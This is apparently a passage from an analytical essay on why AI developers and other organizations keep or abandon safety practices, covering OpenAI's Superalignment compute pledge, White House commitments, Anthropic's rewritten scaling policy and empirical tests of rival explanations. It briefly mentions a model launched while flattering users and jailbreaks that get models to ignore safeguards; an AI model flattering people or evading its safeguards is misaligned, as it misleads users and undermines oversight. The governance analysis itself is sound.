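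Another explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, its result rested on a fall from roughly 56 deaths to 32, and surgical teams may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* adds that results improved even though teams did not complete every item, which started a debate about whether the checklist or a wider change in culture had caused the improvement. Ontario's patients also had a much lower death rate to begin with, so there may have been less room to improve.

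Both explanations are probably partly right. It is hard to believe that a checklist halved deaths when teams only partly followed it, and just as hard to believe that a whole province complied perfectly. If staff didn't use the checklist, hospitals should put more effort into training, but if the checklist never did much, that training would be wasted. Ontario's compliance figures couldn't establish whether staff used the checklist because the hospitals reported the figures themselves. An AI developer that counts how many launches had a completed safety review will have the same difficulty.

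### Lessons that wear off

A practice that works may still lose support a few years after the failure that prompted it. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) studied drug companies that had made serious errors. The companies learned from an error and became safer, then gradually returned to other goals and forgot much of what they had learned, until another serious error made them focus on safety again.

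Most research on learning from accidents examines how much a company learns, not how long it keeps the lesson. A company can forget a lesson even if it keeps every document, because the people who remember why a slow step exists move to other jobs, and their successors see only the delay. The problem is worse when a safeguard works, since one that has prevented every accident for three years looks much like one that was never needed.

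OpenAI's attention similarly drifted from sycophancy to user engagement in 2025, but the company kept its sycophancy tests, so a practice can continue after attention moves away from the problem that prompted it. It is too early to know whether the monitoring and escalation rules that developers introduced after the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 will last.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

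In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

That month, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Fortune's sources were unnamed and may have had grievances, but Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

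The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. OpenAI never explained publicly how it would count the 20%, or whether it would spread the amount evenly over the four years. The 20% was also based on OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023. If a developer's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total a year later and about 2% the year after that. A promise that sounded very large could therefore have come to require only a small share of OpenAI's computing power, which makes the reported refusals more striking.

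The team hired researchers and published results. It had prominent leaders, a clear subject and a public promise of resources, but it seems to have lacked control over those resources, because it still had to ask for computing power that product teams also wanted. Sutskever's position had also weakened, because he had supported Altman's removal and Altman returned within days.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into a four-year promise. Safety work by other teams may deserve to count toward the 20%, or researchers may not yet have been able to make good use of so much computing power, but the company published no figures that would support either explanation.

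### Promises to the White House

The same month, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two of the researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

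The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for particular commitments differed even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
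| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The 17% comes from the paper's abstract. Its results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the others scored at most 66.7%, as the paper also reports.

Companies also scored higher for joining information-sharing forums than for showing that information was shared. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, but only 44% showed that they belonged to one that shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not earn that point, although it had the highest overall score.

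This looks a lot like decoupling, but the study can't prove it. Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and the companies had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. A developer with excellent security might have good reasons to say nothing about it, and some of the 11 companies with zeros barely develop models of their own. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for documents that met a minimum standard, so a company with good paperwork and weak practice would score well.

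### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) barred the company from training or deploying models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

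Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment. The company's main reason was that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the less careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. The new version therefore separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it hasn't.

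Anthropic replaced the old rule with a promise of regular Risk Reports on its models and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't assess the quality of the results.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He defends the rewrite in *responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), based on what he saw the old policy do inside the company. In his view, the old policy worked well against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Protecting against them required researchers, engineers, customer staff and outside partners to cooperate, although most of them had other priorities. The policy made this protection an official goal, and the Responsible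 Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

The effect on security was more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

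Karnofsky thinks the policy did harm at the next levels of danger. It implied that Anthropic would need to protect its models from attackers backed by governments, and he saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause of several years. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and gives the example of a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

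He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out a risk from biological weapons, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long period like this, in which a developer can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the change means that Anthropic will no longer necessarily hold back an unsafe model if someone else has released one first. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old commitment, for example, can't easily recover the years they spent there.

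Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, particularly if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which a developer would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read that as applying only when competitors also delayed. The critics have the stronger argument here. A safeguard that applies only if everyone else adopts it is worth much less than an unconditional one, and Anthropic could have made the condition much clearer in 2023.

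### When a revision counts as learning

A new policy isn't worse than the old one just because people were wrong about whether the old promise was firm. Cyert and March observed that companies learn partly by changing their rules, and a developer that could never loosen a rule would probably write very weak ones. Karnofsky similarly asks people to judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonorable.

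Learning and giving up can be hard to tell apart, because in both cases a company finds a target too hard and replaces it with an easier one, as when an organization lowers its aspiration level until its performance meets it. The timing of Anthropic's change gives some evidence about which this was. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so it was not a last-minute response to one inconvenient test result. But the rule was getting closer to constraining Anthropic. Two weeks before the new policy, the company wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research ability, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. That supports both Karnofsky's worry about distorted judgments and the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the rule because it was about to constrain the company.

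It also matters whether a company tightens the rules. By July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy. One gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The May 2025 change to the company's security standard had loosened the rules.

The roadmap offers a more direct test, because its goals have dates. By April, Anthropic had met two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing a report on data retention. A company can do both without reducing any risk. A third goal was harder to meet without real progress. Anthropic had to build an internal method that found jailbreaks as well as or better than everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports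 that the company succeeded in October, almost three months early. Finishing early suggests real effort, but the target may also have been a little easy, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

In November, although the new policy had not required it, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had also held back the general release of new models until it could improve its filters against misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

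Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining counts against the fear that it would use its new freedom only to speed up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause doesn't fully answer the critics, because the old rule was supposed to hold even when leaders didn't want to stop, whereas Anthropic chose this pause and can end it when it likes. The company was also under unusual pressure, having just listed its shares amid protests outside its headquarters. Its share price rose about 7% after the announcement, and a pause that investors punished would be better evidence.

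### What keeps a practice in use

Four things might predict whether a practice lasts: someone responsible for it, a budget, a check by outsiders, and a recent failure. The table shows which of these were present in each of the main cases, where the public record is sufficient to tell.

| Practice | Owner | Budget | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Public report and bug bounty | Used as designed |
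| Checklist in Ontario | Each hospital | Unclear | Mostly the hospitals' own reports | Disputed, perhaps form only |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not enough for the highest levels | Critics and a public log of changes | Revised openly |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Two leaders, until they left | Promised but reportedly withheld | None | Dropped |

A budget seems to matter most. The Superalignment team's owners were more distinguished than those of most safety practices, and they still couldn't get the computing power. An owner helps mainly when a practice depends on many departments, as the jailbreak safeguards did, because someone has to notice when one department stops doing its part.

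An outside check works only if it tests the practice itself, as when people try to break a filter. Reading a hospital's compliance report shows only that someone filled it in. Publishing reports can still help a little. Karnofsky noticed that when colleagues wanted to weaken a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. This probably does more to make companies revise safeguards openly than to stop them from revising them.

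None of the four practices began after a recent failure at the organization that adopted it, so the table can't be used to test that predictor. Evidence from the drug companies suggests that a practice gets a few years of support after a failure, long enough to give it a budget and an owner if somebody acts quickly. Four cases are far too few to separate the effects of the other predictors, especially since companies tend to fund the practices they already intend to use.

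The White House accord should be a better test, because its six signatories are all due to start with a safety team and an outside auditor. If budget is what matters, the signatories should differ a year later in how many people their safety teams have and in whether their auditors have tested any safeguards themselves.

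## Bounded rationality against rival explanations

The people who decide a safety practice's budget also want to beat competitors, please colleagues and act on their own convictions. Bounded rationality largely leaves out these motives, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the outcomes attributed to it. The main alternative explanations are profit, power, leaders' beliefs and imitation.

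Any of these theories can explain why a company turned a practice down. They differ more on five patterns in the earlier cases: long delays between a practice being ready and a company adopting it, fixes close to the last failure, bursts of adoption around deadlines, techniques that need few resources but that nobody uses, and different choices by companies under the same pressure.

### Profit

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a strong version of the profit explanation. Frontier models are very expensive to train, so developers depend on investors and on the companies that supply their computing power. These backers have to justify the spending and can take their money elsewhere. A developer that put safety ahead of profit would fall behind, so only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier. On this account, they can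 be expected to drop voluntary safety policies that get in the way of profit.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department supports part of this argument. In early 2026, Anthropic held out against the department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But Anthropic was still among the leading developers in November, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only profit-maximizers survive.

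*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that people with direct knowledge of the risks feared executives would choose profit over safety. These fears are evidence of what well-informed people expected executives to do, which is weaker than evidence of an actual decision. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

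A developer may also give up less than it seems by holding a model back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said the model was one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, but a company can evidently benefit from a model without releasing it.

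Profit and bounded rationality both predict that developers will favor cheap practices. But if profit alone determined their choices, developers would quickly adopt any cheap practice that might prevent an expensive scandal, and those under the same commercial pressure would make similar choices. Bounded rationality predicts neither quick adoption nor similar choices, because developers notice different things at different times.

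The summer of 2026 was a fairly good test of whether companies under equal pressure make the same choices, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. On August 14, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Four days later, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September, OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was updating its models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. By November, however, Anthropic was delaying its own training.

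Competition doesn't easily explain why the two companies made opposite choices and then each took the other's position. A defender of that explanation could reply that Astra was a riskier model, or that pausing was good business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. He may be right, but if pausing and not pausing both count as maximizing profit, the explanation doesn't predict which one a company will choose.

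### Power

Safety staff may lose simply because they control very little. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) notes that in February 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that very capable AI benefits everyone. But headcount is a poor measure of power, since five people who can block a launch have more power than 50 who can only write reports.

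The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains how a company might take risks that nearly all its staff oppose. Suppose a developer must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. The first option has an expected loss of about 10% of the company's value and the second about 20%, so a company that cared only about money would choose the first.

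The employees might all prefer the second option and still not get it. The company may have hired people who happen to underestimate the danger. Someone who objects may be replaced by someone who won't, so there is little point in objecting alone. Or recognizing the danger may require three facts known to three teams that rarely talk. Nobody has to plan any of this. The essay uses these mechanisms to argue that such a company could exist and does not present them as a description of real ones.

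One commenter, leogao, who works at OpenAI, thought selective hiring was very real, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave under the stress. They doubted secrecy between teams mattered much. In their experience, safety research gets a big boost if it improves a model's abilities or could prevent an embarrassing failure in the current product. They knew of only one person who had arguably been fired for acting on worries about extinction, and the circumstances were complicated. This is one insider's guess, but it suggests that weak safety teams and narrow attention reinforce each other.

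Power and bounded rationality both predict that companies will neglect practices that burden other teams, but they imply different remedies. A reminder may be enough if leaders have overlooked a good practice, but if the practice hurts somebody's interests, a reminder will do little until those interests change.

J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. The economist David Atkin and his colleagues gave some soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new cutting method that wasted less material. It lowered total costs by about 1%, a useful saving for firms with an average profit margin of 8%. But only five firms had adopted it after 15 months. Most workers earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. Some workers told the owners that it didn't reduce costs.

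The researchers then reminded one group of owners about the method and offered a new demonstration. None of the 13 firms in this group adopted it in the next six months. In another group of 13, they also explained why employees might be resisting, and offered one worker at each stage of production a month's wages if he showed the owner that he could use the method. Five of these firms adopted it.

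Interests mattered more than forgetfulness, at least in this small sample. But the workers who stopped the new method had hardly any formal power, and they succeeded by giving the owners bad information. Cyert and March allowed for this kind of slanted information, so the experiment counts against the simplest version of bounded rationality but not against theirs.

### Leaders' beliefs

Perhaps companies adopt whatever their leaders think is important. *Upper Echelons Theory* reviews the best-known version of this idea, Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason's 1984 argument that a company's strategy reflects its top managers' knowledge and values. Later studies found that managers' characteristics matter more where managers have more freedom to act, for example more in the computer industry than in natural gas. If so, the theory should work well for AI developers, whose founders often have a lot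 of freedom. It also fits Bill Gates's security memo and Mark Zuckerberg's decision to show Facebook's users fewer viral videos.

The evidence on what AI leaders believe is contradictory. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. But an insider quoted in Fortune (2026) in September thought that more senior people were more worried. By this account, the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If the insider is right, making leaders more worried would not change much.

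Leaders' beliefs also don't explain the events of August well. Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two companies, yet OpenAI paused first, even though the difference in philosophy between Altman and Amodei had not reversed over the summer. A better explanation is that OpenAI had just learned something alarming about one model, but that explanation depends much more on the information that reached leaders than on their values.

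Hambrick and Mason built their theory on bounded rationality, so the two theories overlap. In their account, managers see only part of a situation, notice only some of what they see, and interpret it through their own experience. A later study found that managers' attention partly explains their effect on strategy. The theories differ on what happens when a leader leaves. If leaders' beliefs determine which safety practices a company uses, a new chief executive should quickly change those practices. If routines and attention channels matter more, most practices should outlast the person who introduced them. Leaders' beliefs also don't explain why a dozen companies would adopt the same practice within days of a summit.

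### Imitation

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described three pressures to explain why organizations in the same field become similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organization depends on. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same training and standards to each employer. Mimetic pressure leads organizations that are unsure what works to copy others. DiMaggio and Powell thought that unclear goals and poorly understood technology affected how alike organizations became, and AI developers have both.

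The frontier safety frameworks fit this explanation very well, because companies published similar outlines at almost the same time. The leading developers have also converged on vocabulary, and by August 2026 they were all talking about "pacing" AI development and had signed a joint letter on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. A company that mainly wants to look responsible has little reason to make those checks.

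However, similar behavior doesn't prove imitation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic responded in similar ways to their cybersecurity incidents. Either company might have copied the other, but two companies with the same kind of accident would probably consider similar fixes independently.

Bounded rationality also predicts plenty of copying, because copying is a sensible shortcut for people with limited time. Companies that copy to save effort should adopt practices outsiders can't see, such as a better method for setting a filter's alarm threshold, as readily as visible ones. Companies that copy for legitimacy will favor visible practices, such as a published policy or a safety committee. Nobody has compared how readily companies copy the two kinds of practice, partly because researchers can't see the internal ones either.

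### Eight cases compared

In the table below, "for" means that the outcome was likely if the explanation is right, given what was known beforehand. "Against" means that a different outcome was more likely on that basis, and "silent" means that the explanation gives no clear prediction or can't be applied without facts that outsiders don't have.

| Case | Bounded rationality | Profit | Power | Leaders' beliefs | Imitation |
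|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches a flattering model without a sycophancy test | For | For | For | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests after repairing one service | For | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic searches its old test records only after OpenAI's disclosure | For | Against | Silent | Against | Silent |
| Companies publish safety frameworks around the Paris summit | For | Silent | Silent | Against | For |
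| Boeing rejects synthetic airspeed for the 737 MAX | Against | For | For | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI holds back its text watermark | Against | For | Silent | Silent | Against |
| OpenAI reportedly denies its Superalignment team computing power | Silent | For | For | Against | Silent |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Silent | Against | Silent | For | For |

Bounded rationality and profit each have four cases for them and two against, but they agree only about the flattering model. Bounded rationality best explains the cases where nobody with authority asked the right question in time. It poorly explains Boeing and the watermark, where managers knew about a working solution and turned it down. Those are the cases that profit explains best. Profit poorly explains the case of Anthropic's records, which would have been cheap to check earlier.

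Bounded rationality can fit the Boeing case if managers treated "no simulator training" as a minimum that every design had to meet. They may well have done so, but the theory didn't predict which minimum Boeing would choose, so the case isn't evidence for it.

The lack of cases against the power explanation is weak evidence for it, because outsiders usually infer who had power from who won. Applied this way, the explanation can't fail. It would be more useful if somebody listed beforehand who could stop a launch, spend money or hire staff.

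Several other marks are debatable. The Superalignment case is marked "against" for the explanation based on leaders' beliefs because the company had publicly promised the computing power. If Altman never thought the team's work was important, the mark should be "for". Anthropic's delay is marked "against" for the profit explanation, although its share price rose after the announcement. Changing just these two marks would alter the ranking, so the scores are less informative than the split between practices that leaders overlooked and those they rejected.

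### Famous cases and hindsight

Whoever fills in a table like this already knows how each case ended. The cases are also a poor sample, because most became known through a scandal, a lawsuit, a leak or a company's own announcement. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which studies Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX. They chose the three disasters for their exceptionally full records and accept that such cases show how organizations drift toward failure but not how often drifting organizations fail.

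Overruled warnings found after a disaster can mislead investigators, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers make 1,000 launches, and managers overrule a written warning in 300 of them. Suppose also that 1% of launches go badly wrong, whether or not anyone warned against them. Ten launches will end in disaster, about three of them after an overruled warning. Investigators will find those three memos, and each will look like the moment when the company should have stopped. But the warnings did not help predict which launches would fail, and about 297 other launches went ahead over a warning without trouble.

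Knowing the outcome also affects how people interpret motives. When a company loosens its safety policy, as Anthropic did, outsiders struggle to tell whether it is learning or drifting. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the dates of policy revisions with the dates of new safety information and competitors' moves. Revisions should follow the safety information if the company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time if it is drifting.

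This is a good idea, but it would be difficult to apply to 2026. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework soon after finding that Astra might be dangerous. It was also preparing to sell shares and competing with Anthropic's newest models, so a revision that month would follow both safety information and competitive events. Researchers would need to look at what the revision changed, and preferably have someone who didn't know the date judge whether it loosened the policy.

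Most research on AI companies relies on what people remember or choose to tell. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews as a main method and only two ran controlled experiments. In the earlier studies, developers who tested for fairness usually did so after a public incident or because an individual pushed for it. From 2023, more companies had established procedures. The early pattern fits problemistic search and internal advocacy, but people also remember a scandal or a persistent colleague more easily than a routine budget meeting.

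Bounded rationality is hard to test against rival explanations because it can fit almost any outcome. If a company adopts a practice after an accident, we can call it problemistic search. If it adopts one before an accident, we can say somebody already had a solution ready, and if it adopts nothing, we can say nobody was paying attention. Explanations based on profit are just as flexible, since we can describe almost any safety decision as good or bad for business.

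### A study of 73 trials

The closest thing to a proper test is *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023), which studied 73 experiments that a behavioral science team ran with 30 US cities from 2015 to 2019. Each experiment tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice to people with unpaid traffic fines. The researchers had the team's full records, including experiments that failed. Starting in 2021, they asked each city department whether it had kept using the new version.

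Cities adopted only 27% of the changes, even though the conditions for adoption were unusually good. The changes were cheap, the cities had helped design them, and staff had already dealt with legal and political objections.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
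| The city already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The message was new | 12% (6 of 52) |

Adoption depended mainly on whether the city already had a routine for sending the message. Staff in cities with a routine only had to change the wording, whereas elsewhere someone had to set up a new process, and the cities that failed to adopt a new message generally sent nothing. The strength of the evidence hardly mattered. Larger improvements were somewhat more likely to be kept, but that difference could have been chance.

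Cost doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences between cities don't seem to explain it either, because it also appeared within individual cities. The researchers attribute it to organizational inertia. City staff told them that greater priority from decision-makers would help most, and ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last. The researchers estimate that the cities gained only a third of the improvement that adopting every effective change would have brought.

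This strongly supports bounded rationality as the explanation for one of the five patterns, cheap techniques left unused. For AI developers, it suggests that an extra question in an existing launch review is much more likely to be adopted than a new review. But cities don't have competitors and reminder letters don't threaten anyone's job, so most of the conditions under which profit or power would matter were absent from the study. Departments that already sent a message may also have cared more about the subject in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

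The study also gives a reason to distrust expert opinion about adoption. The academics and behavioral science staff it surveyed predicted the overall adoption rate fairly well, at 32%, but they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, when the actual advantage was 55.

### How to test the explanations on AI developers

Nobody seems to have done anything similar for safety practices at AI developers. A good study would start with a list of available techniques, drawn up before anyone knew which ones companies would adopt. It would have to include techniques that nobody was promoting, since a list of topics people were already arguing about would leave out the neglected ones. For each technique and company, researchers would record:

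- how well it works, what it costs and which teams would have to do extra work
- whether it has an internal advocate, and what that person can approve or block
- whether it fits into an existing review, and whether a deadline or a related failure is close
- what the company's leaders have said about the risk, and which competitors already use the technique

Supporters of each explanation would then write down the chance that a given company would adopt a given technique within a year. Suppose a technique is cheap and effective, but nobody at the company advocates it, it doesn't fit into an existing review, and no recent failure has prompted interest in it. A supporter of the profit explanation might say 80%, and a supporter of bounded rationality 20%. If the company doesn't adopt the technique, their squared errors are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, respectively. The explanation with the lowest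 average error over many predictions would be the most useful, even if a rival gave a more persuasive account of a particular case.

The number of predictions needed depends on the size of the effect. Researchers would need about 80 pairs of a technique and a company in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 40% and 20%, by the usual statistical standard. They would need about a dozen to detect a gap as large as the one in the city study. Six developers and 30 techniques would give 180 pairs, but decisions within one company affect each other, and six companies are very few for comparing leaders or levels of competition.

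A developer could also run a small experiment, randomly assigning product teams to three groups. The first would get a new safety test as part of a review they already hold, the second would have to set up a separate process for it, and the third would set up the separate process but get credit in their performance reviews for using it. If the credit made a large difference and the existing review didn't, incentives would be a bigger obstacle than attention.

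Getting access would be the hardest part. Companies might also adopt a few techniques from the list just to look good. Evaluators who already work inside a developer, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could keep the list confidential and publish the predictions and results a year or two later. They would need permission to record practices that nobody at the company had discussed, as well as those the company was proud of.
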